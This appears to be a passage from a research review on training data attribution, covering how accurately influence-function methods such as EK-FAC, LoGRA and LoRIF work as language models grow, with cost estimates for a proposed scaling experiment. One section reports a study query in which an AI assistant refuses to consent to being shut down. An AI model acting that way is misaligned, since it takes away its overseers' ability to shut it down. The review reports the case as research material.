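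Part of the disagreement must be noise in the scores. Each set of scores came from only three models, trained on different random subsets, and Khaddaj and colleagues do not report how well two independent sets agree at the same size. If that agreement were also only 0.28 at both 350 and 760 million parameters, the true agreement between those sizes could be perfect. Noise is a plausible explanation because the CIFAR-10 results look like two noisy estimates of the same effects. Scores from a network 1,000 times smaller than the target correlated at only 0.33 with the target's own scores, yet predicted the behavior of its retrained copies almost as well. The appendix therefore does not support the assumption that documents affect the two sizes alike, though it does not prove that they affect them differently.

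Near-perfect agreement about sources is compatible with almost none about documents. Suppose that a document's effect on each model is the sum of two parts. One is common to its source and the same for both models, and the other is particular to the document and unrelated between the models. If the correlation between the two models' effects is $r$ for single documents and the particular parts vary equally in both models, then for blocks of $n$ documents from one source it is

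$$\rho_n=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With $r=0.01$ and $n=10{,}000$, this gives 0.99, because the particular parts average out over the block while the common part accumulates. Within a source, the correlation is zero. A small model could correctly rank chemistry pages above sports pages for a sentence about ethanol, yet give no information about which chemistry page mattered. People who use attribution usually want to identify the page, because they could have guessed the subject.

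The same arithmetic explains how a proxy can be good for choosing training data. Khaddaj and colleagues used each proxy's scores to select about 9 per cent of the 80 million examples, then trained the 760-million-parameter model on them. With every proxy, the model did much better than one trained on random examples, and the advantage began to shrink only when the proxy's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's. If the smallest proxy's scores and the large model's scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.16, the examples selected using the proxy would average about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean on the large model's scores, which is a substantial advantage over seven million examples. But if only the top 80 examples, one in a million, were selected using each model's scores, the chance that the two lists shared even one would be below 1 per cent. Real scores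 have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the lists might overlap more.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found a comparable contrast in six sizes of the open Pythia models. Broad patterns were similar across sizes. For instance, the average contribution of training examples peaked in the middle of pretraining in all but the 160-million-parameter model. The mix of subjects among the 5 per cent of examples that contributed most varied more from size to size.

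There is also reason to expect data changes to affect small and large models differently, because larger models learn more from each exposure to a fact, as the experiments with injected passages showed. Suppose that 40 pages state a fact and that with $n$ of them the query loss is $1+4e^{-n/50}$ for a small model and $1+4e^{-n/5}$ for a large one. Removing all 40 raises the loss by 2.2 for the small model and 4.0 for the large one, so the pages matter to both. Removing one raises it by 0.036 and 0.0003, so using the small model as a proxy would overstate that page's influence on the large one. If only one page states the fact, removing it raises the loss by 0.08 for the small model and 0.73 for the large one, so the proxy would miss most of the influence of rare documents.

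Experimenters could measure how well small and large models agree about documents' effects without detecting the effect of any single document. They would train both sizes on the same random halves of a corpus and correlate the two sets of query losses. If document effects are additive, this correlation equals the correlation between the two models' document effects, because the documents in a random half, unlike those from one source, have no shared effect that builds up when summed. Training with two seeds per subset would show how much of any shortfall is noise. At the Olmo 3 7B run's price per operation, training 760-million-parameter models on 100 subsets with two seeds each would cost about $24,000, and the 125-million-parameter runs would add less than $1,000. The closest published test is another experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues, which covered four CIFAR-10 test images. They removed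 random, influential or similar training images and found that the responses of wide and narrow networks varied together.

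## Whether a method that is accurate on small models stays accurate at frontier scale

Small and large models may respond differently to the same documents, but that need not matter if researchers compute the attribution scores on the large model itself. They still need a reason to think the scores are accurate. Since they cannot retrain the large model, the reason usually comes from tests on small ones. The argument has three premises:

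1. On a small model, the method's scores agree well with the results of retraining.
2. The method's approximations are no less accurate on a large model.
3. The two models trained in similar enough ways for the small-model result to apply.

If all three are true, the method should be accurate on the large model too.

### How accurate the methods are on small models

*LoRIF* reports LDS for six methods on GPT2-small, using random halves of WikiText-103. EK-FAC scored 0.394, LoRIF 0.343, LoGRA 0.312, TrackStar 0.262, the plain product of gradients 0.058 and representation similarity 0.010. Scores after pretraining on web text are mostly lower, and MAGIC's nearly perfect scores come from fine-tuning with randomness held fixed. Small-model tests therefore support the modest claim that some methods are better than others and the best ones capture part of the real effect.

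The most accurate method on a small model is often too slow for a large one. EK-FAC took 20 hours to score 487 queries on GPT2-small because it recomputes every training gradient. LoGRA took three and a half minutes because it uses stored, compressed gradients. Researchers compress the gradients much further on larger models, so an accuracy result for LoGRA on GPT2-small comes from a more exact calculation than the one they run at 70 billion parameters.

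The table shows how much further. The middle columns give the share of each gradient that LoGRA keeps and how many entries that is for a square weight matrix as wide as the model (768, 4,096 or 8,192).

| Model | Share of gradient kept | Numbers kept per square matrix | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 1/64 | 9,216 | 0.312 |
| GPT2-small | 1/256 | 2,304 | 0.214 |
| GPT2-small | 1/1,024 | 576 | 0.137 |
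| Olmo 3 7B | 1/16,384 | 1,024 | not measured |
| Apertus-70B | 1/262,144 | 256 | not measured |

The tiny shares at the bottom are less alarming than they look. When a random projection reduces two gradients of length 1 to $k$ numbers each, the error in their estimated similarity has a standard deviation of roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$, however long the gradients were originally. A larger corpus makes chance matches more likely, but only slowly. Among $N$ unrelated documents, the highest similarity produced by projection error alone is about

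$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{k}}.$$

With $k=10{,}000$, this is 0.050 for the 232,585 blocks of WikiText-103 and 0.066 for the 3.87 billion documents in the Olmo 3 7B mix.

The count per matrix is more worrying because it also falls as models grow, although large models partly make up for this by having more layers. But the guarantee about projection error covers only the plain product of gradients, which scored just 0.058 at the mildest compression in the table, so most of LoGRA's accuracy seems to come from its curvature correction. LoGRA estimates the curvature after compression and then inverts it, which can magnify errors in directions where the estimated curvature is small.

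### Whether curvature stays simple

Studies of neural networks often find that the loss curves steeply in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. If this also holds for very large models, a short summary of the curvature could be enough at any size. LoRIF relies on this. It keeps the $r$ steepest directions $v_i$ in each layer, with strengths $\sigma_i^2$, and treats all the others as flat. With damping constant $\lambda$, a document's score in that layer is

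$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[g_q^{\top}g_z-\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda}\,(v_i^{\top}g_q)(v_i^{\top}g_z)\right],$$

where $g_q$ and $g_z$ are the compressed gradients of the query and the document. The sum removes most of the similarity in directions where much of the corpus pulls on the parameters. What remains should be more specific to the query and the document.

On GPT2-small, *LoRIF* finds that approximating the curvature matrix with a limited number of directions gives nearly the same LDS as using the full matrix. The best GPT2-small result used 16,384 directions per layer, but the runs on Olmo 3 7B used 256 and those on Apertus-70B used 512. For a square matrix in Olmo 3 7B, 256 directions are 0.4 per cent of the 65,536 dimensions left after compression. The approximation may still be good with so few directions, but the evidence from GPT2-small is for a version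 that keeps many more.

Concentrated curvature also helps less with rare knowledge. Influence functions give most weight to the flat directions, and LoRIF treats these as equally flat, ignoring any differences among them. A method could therefore estimate the effect of broad topics well at every model size and still misjudge the effect of individual documents.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), an early study, found that influence estimates became less accurate as a small feed-forward network grew wider. The rank correlation between the estimates and retraining results fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the width of the layers rose from 8 to 50 units. The paper also found that a common shortcut for inverting the curvature matrix was less accurate in deeper networks. These results show that accuracy can fall as a model grows even when the formula stays the same, but networks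 this small are weak evidence of what happens as language models grow from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters.

Some methods also have settings that researchers tune by retraining. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) estimates influence by sampling many slight variations of a trained model. In a fine-tuning test with 4,096 training sequences, its LDS depended strongly on the sampler's settings, and the paper describes the interaction between these settings in language models as poorly understood. Researchers can try several values on a small model and keep the best, but on a frontier model, where retraining is infeasible, they would have to guess or choose the values that give the most convincing lists of influential training examples.

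### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* covers the largest models on which influence functions have been studied in detail. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four pretrained models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most queries, they searched at least 10 million training sequences of 512 tokens each, a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

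"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" judged that retraining would take too much compute, so it compared EK-FAC with the PBRF instead. The PBRF is the result of making a trained model unlearn one example while changing little else. The comparison covered small networks and, with five queries, an 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as an older, much slower method did, and better than the plain product of gradients did. For the 810-million-parameter model, the PBRF was itself estimated by running many training steps, because there was no guarantee of solving for it accurately. The paper did not repeat the comparison on its three larger models.

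Grosse and colleagues made two simplifications that matter for the larger models. They calculated influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed. To save memory on the largest models, they also split each layer's curvature into blocks and ignored interactions between blocks.

They did check one shortcut on the full 52-billion-parameter model. To score many queries in a single pass over the data, they compressed the query gradients to rank 32, writing each gradient matrix as a sum of 32 rank-one matrices. The scores were almost the same as with uncompressed query gradients. Like Heo and colleagues' comparisons with EK-FAC, this check does not show that the slower calculation predicts the results of retraining.

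Even that agreement may depend on the setting. Sindlinger and colleagues compared several ways of computing EK-FAC and K-FAC scores on their largest model (356 million parameters), using 16 query pairs per phenomenon and 500,000 candidate sentences. Two versions using random projections ranked the sentences very similarly, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.97, but their correlations with a version using rank-32 query gradients were only 0.20 to 0.75. Precision at 10 differed less, with every version within 6 percentage points of the best. It is unclear which approximation caused the disagreement, but different versions of "EK-FAC" can evidently rank most of a corpus quite differently.

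### Why influential text becomes more abstract

Grosse and colleagues' main finding about model size is that the kind of text with the most influence changes as models grow. One query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential sequences shared short strings with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a science fiction passage in which a ship's computer does not want its crew to leave.

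Other queries followed the same pattern. For a word problem about selling clips, one highly ranked sequence for the smallest model was a legal document about clips in a lift, while one for the largest model worked through a calculation about numbers of friends. For two queries, the top ten English sequences had almost no influence on the Korean and Turkish translations in the smallest model, but their influence increased in larger models. Simple facts were an exception. For a sentence about how economists measure inflation, influential text contained the answer even in the smallest model.

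If larger models learn from more abstract similarities, a method that mostly matches words could predict what influences a small model fairly well and then fail on a large one. Tests on small models would also tend to understate the advantage of a method that can detect those similarities.

However, this finding comes from the method whose accuracy is in question. The lists could also change because EK-FAC behaves differently at different sizes, possibly because of the extra approximation on the largest models. The queries could also be a reason, because many of the responses came from an assistant built on a larger model than any of the four. The smallest model therefore probably assigned some of their words very low probability. Such words have large gradients, which could rank sequences containing the same words higher. Giving each model queries that it predicts about equally well could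 test this.

The sizes of the scores also changed. Grosse and colleagues report the influence of the example sequences they print, as the estimated change in the log-probability of the whole response from adding one copy of the sequence to the training data:

| Query | 810M | 52B |
|---|---|---|
| Why an AI should not trade harmlessness for helpfulness | 0.681 | 0.126 |
| How economists measure inflation | 0.122 | 0.055 |
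| A joke about the prime minister of Canada | 2.570 | 0.096 |
| Word problem about clips | 0.411 | 0.081 |
| Binary search program | 0.149 | 0.015 |

The scores are 2 to 27 times smaller for the largest model. These are selected examples, and a few were second or third on the list, so the ratios are a rough guide. If single documents do have smaller effects in larger models, a method needs to be more precise in those models to rank documents as well as it does in smaller ones.

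### How redundancy makes the approximation worse

Even an exact influence function can be less accurate for a larger model. In the earlier example of 40 pages that state the same fact, the query loss with $n$ of them was $1+4e^{-n/50}$ for a small model and $1+4e^{-n/5}$ for a large one. An influence function multiplies the slope at $n=40$ by the number of pages removed. For the removal of 20 pages, this gives:

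| Model | Predicted rise in loss | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Large | 0.0054 | 0.072 |

The prediction is too low by 19 per cent for the small model and by a factor of 13 for the large one, whose loss is already nearly flat at $n=40$. If another part of the query depends on a rare document, the influence function will overstate that document's importance relative to the 20 common pages, and a test on the small model would not reveal this error.

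### How the training differs

Most small-model tests use fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and published results suggest that this difference alone can change which method is best. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AirRep, the text encoder that Dagli and colleagues later tested in pretraining. Sun, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B for two passes on each of 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples, and trained the encoder to predict which subsets would most improve the model's predictions on a given text.

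On four datasets that its encoder had not trained on, AirRep's average LDS was 0.262, compared with 0.185 for LoGRA and 0.077 for GTE, the general-purpose encoder that Sun and colleagues started from. In Dagli and colleagues' pretraining experiments, all three methods scored about the same, between roughly 0.10 and 0.13. The models were similar in size, so size is unlikely to explain why AirRep no longer scored higher. AirRep had learned from the outcomes of fine-tuning, and what it learned apparently did not carry over to pretraining. However, LoGRA also stopped outscoring GTE, even though it had not learned from such outcomes.

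Frontier models also go through later stages of training, such as fine-tuning on conversations and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its responses. Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models, so they describe their results as showing which text helped put a response in the model's initial repertoire, not why the finished assistant chose it. They are also unsure how far their conclusions apply to the larger model behind the assistant.

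Later training stages also adjust the parameters for a different objective, so the assumptions behind an influence function for pretraining data hold less well. Quirke and colleagues attribute behaviours that have no single correct text by sampling several responses to a prompt, scoring them with a language model, and using the scores to compute the gradient of a reinforcement-learning objective. This extends attribution to a wider range of queries, but it does not account for how later training changed the effect of a pretraining document.

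Zhang and colleagues note that LDS assesses a method for a whole class of training runs. A method could therefore score high on small models and still be wrong about the one large model that people want to explain.

### Accuracy measured at several sizes

Dagli and colleagues appear to have published the only LDS figures that compare the same methods across several sizes of language model. LoGRA's score hardly changed between 286 million and 1.38 billion parameters, and the other methods' scores were almost as stable. These results are the most direct support for the idea that accuracy does not fall with size, but the models differ in size by less than a factor of five, and it is unclear whether the subset models were trained from scratch.

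A stable LDS can also hide a change in accuracy, because the noise ceiling may change with model size, and Dagli and colleagues do not report the ceiling. If it rose from 0.3 to 0.5 while LoGRA's score stayed at 0.114, that score would go from 38 to 23 per cent of the highest possible value. If the ceiling fell, an unchanged score would mean the method was improving.

Sindlinger and colleagues provide evidence from another test. The table gives the percentage of places in K-FAC's top tens that went to sentences of the kind they had removed, as implied by counts in an appendix. It covers all queries, including those that the models had not learned.

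| Phenomenon | 68M tokens | 130M | 1.3B | 5.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 73 | 74 | 50 | 44 |
| Negative polarity | 23 | 22 | 33 | 31 |
| Quantifiers | 67 | 76 | 76 | 77 |
| Question word order | 32 | 41 | 43 | 42 |

Recovery declined clearly only for reflexives as the data grew 80-fold. Most of that decline came between 130 million and 1.3 billion tokens, where the model stayed the same size, so added parameters cannot explain that part. As recovery fell, related sentences took up more of K-FAC's top tens. Sindlinger and colleagues see this as consistent with the shift towards abstract text in larger models. Dai and colleagues' removal experiments showed that models can depend on such sentences, so the decline may not mean that K-FAC became less accurate.

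Several things change at once in the last column. The model grew from 125 million to 356 million parameters, the batch size halved, and the projection stayed at 64 by 64 numbers per matrix, so the larger gradients were compressed more heavily. There was also only one seed. More seeds and a separate comparison of model sizes on the same data would not cost much, since reproducing all the reported experiments would take about 730 processor-hours, or roughly $1,500 at the price used earlier.

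The ranking of methods has been more consistent than these measures of accuracy. LoRIF beat LoGRA on GPT2-small and again on Olmo 3 7B and Apertus-70B, where *LoRIF* used tail-patch instead of retraining. Among these four methods, the plain gradient product came third and representation similarity fourth on both GPT2-small and Olmo 3 7B. However, the curvature correction seemed to matter much less on the larger model. LoGRA scored 5.4 times as high as the plain product on GPT2-small but only 1.3 times as high on Olmo 3 7B. Severe compression may have made the correction less effective, or tail-patch may favour the plain product because tail-patch measures the effect of a gradient step. These explanations cannot be separated because the test changed along with the model. The large-model results also concern fine-tuning data, not pretraining data.

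*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports another ranking of methods that held at a larger size. Its method learns how much weight to give different groups of parameters when comparing gradients. It outperformed the unweighted versions on smaller models and on Llama 3 8B Instruct in a tail-patch test with 500 queries and about 100,000 sequences of web text. The researchers assumed that the model had trained on this text. If it had not, the result would still show that the method predicts the effect of a new training step, but not that it finds the causes of the model's existing behaviour.

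Researchers have therefore found the same methods performing best at different model sizes more often than they have measured how accurate those methods are. Khaddaj and colleagues' experiment on image classifiers doesn't supply the missing measurements, because it tested scores from small networks against a large one. Quirke and colleagues timed gradient collection on models with up to 12 billion parameters, but they compared methods by LDS on GPT-2.

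### An experiment that would measure the trend

An experimenter could test the argument with one method, one corpus and four model sizes. EK-FAC would be a good method to test because it works without compressing the training gradients. The corpus could be 60 billion tokens from the Olmo 3 7B mix, with duplicate documents removed. The experimenter would train models with 50 million, 150 million, 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, using the same 100 random halves of the corpus and two seeds per half at every size. Each run would make one pass over its half, which is about 30 billion tokens.

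*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes a similar procedure, with several retraining runs per subset to average out randomness and bootstrap intervals for the final score. Here the two seeds would also give the noise ceiling. Let $s$ be the correlation between the outcomes of the two seeds across subsets. If the experimenter averages the two outcomes, the ceiling is $\sqrt{2s/(1+s)}$, and the corrected score is

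$$\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{\text{LDS}}{\sqrt{2s/(1+s)}}.$$

For example, if $s=0.09$, the ceiling is 0.41, and an LDS of 0.12 gives a corrected score of 0.30. Comparisons across model sizes should use the corrected score.

At the Olmo 3 7B run's price per operation, the retraining would cost:

| Parameters | Operations per run | Operations for 200 runs | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50M | $9.0\times10^{18}$ | $1.8\times10^{21}$ | 3,100 |
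| 150M | $2.7\times10^{19}$ | $5.4\times10^{21}$ | 9,300 |
| 500M | $9.0\times10^{19}$ | $1.8\times10^{22}$ | 31,000 |
| 1.5B | $2.7\times10^{20}$ | $5.4\times10^{22}$ | 93,000 |
| Total | | $7.9\times10^{22}$ | 136,000 |

Training three models of each size on the whole corpus and scoring every document once on each would add about 6 per cent. Small models often use processors less efficiently, so the total processor time might be twice as high. Even then, it would be less than one training run of Olmo 3 7B takes.

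One hundred subsets may not be enough to detect a gradual decline in accuracy. The earlier estimate of the interval for EK-FAC with 100 retrained models was about ±0.03. If scores are near 0.11, as in Dagli and colleagues' experiments, only a large fall would stand out. Using 400 subsets would halve the interval but raise the retraining cost to about $545,000. A sensible plan is to run the three smaller sizes first and use the results to decide how many subsets the largest needs.

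Before training the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the experimenter should publish a prediction of their corrected score, with an interval. Suppose the corrected scores at the first three sizes are 0.50, 0.44 and 0.38, and each size is about three times the one before. If the score keeps falling by 0.06 per step, it will be 0.32 at the fourth size. If the result falls within the published interval, the experimenter could make another prediction for 5 billion parameters, where the 100-subset design would cost about $310,000. Extrapolating much further would be unwise. The same trend gives 0.24 at 7 billion parameters and about zero at a trillion, but results from four small sizes can't show whether the decline continues or levels off.

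The design should also reveal why accuracy changes:

- **Compression:** The experimenter could compute the scores again with a fixed number of values per matrix, and then with a fixed share of each gradient. If only the compressed scores get worse with size, storage is the main problem.
- **Approximation:** Comparing the scores with the PBRF for a few queries at each size would show whether EK-FAC's approximations are getting worse. Bae and colleagues repeated their five-part breakdown of the error on small networks from 16 to 8,192 units wide and from 1 to 15 layers deep, and a similar breakdown would be useful here.
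- **Amount of training:** With 30 billion tokens for every size, the smallest model sees 600 tokens per parameter and the largest sees 20. Extra runs of the two smallest models at 20 tokens per parameter would show how much this matters, for about $1,000.
- **Text matching:** BM25 and a predictor that ignores the query would show whether the scores contain more than word overlap or the general quality of each subset.

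The experimenter could cover later stages of training by fine-tuning every model on the same 300 million tokens of conversation and measuring the query losses again, which would add about 1 per cent to the retraining compute. If EK-FAC's corrected score fell sharply after fine-tuning even at 50 million parameters, its accuracy on pretrained models would poorly predict its accuracy on finished assistants of any size.
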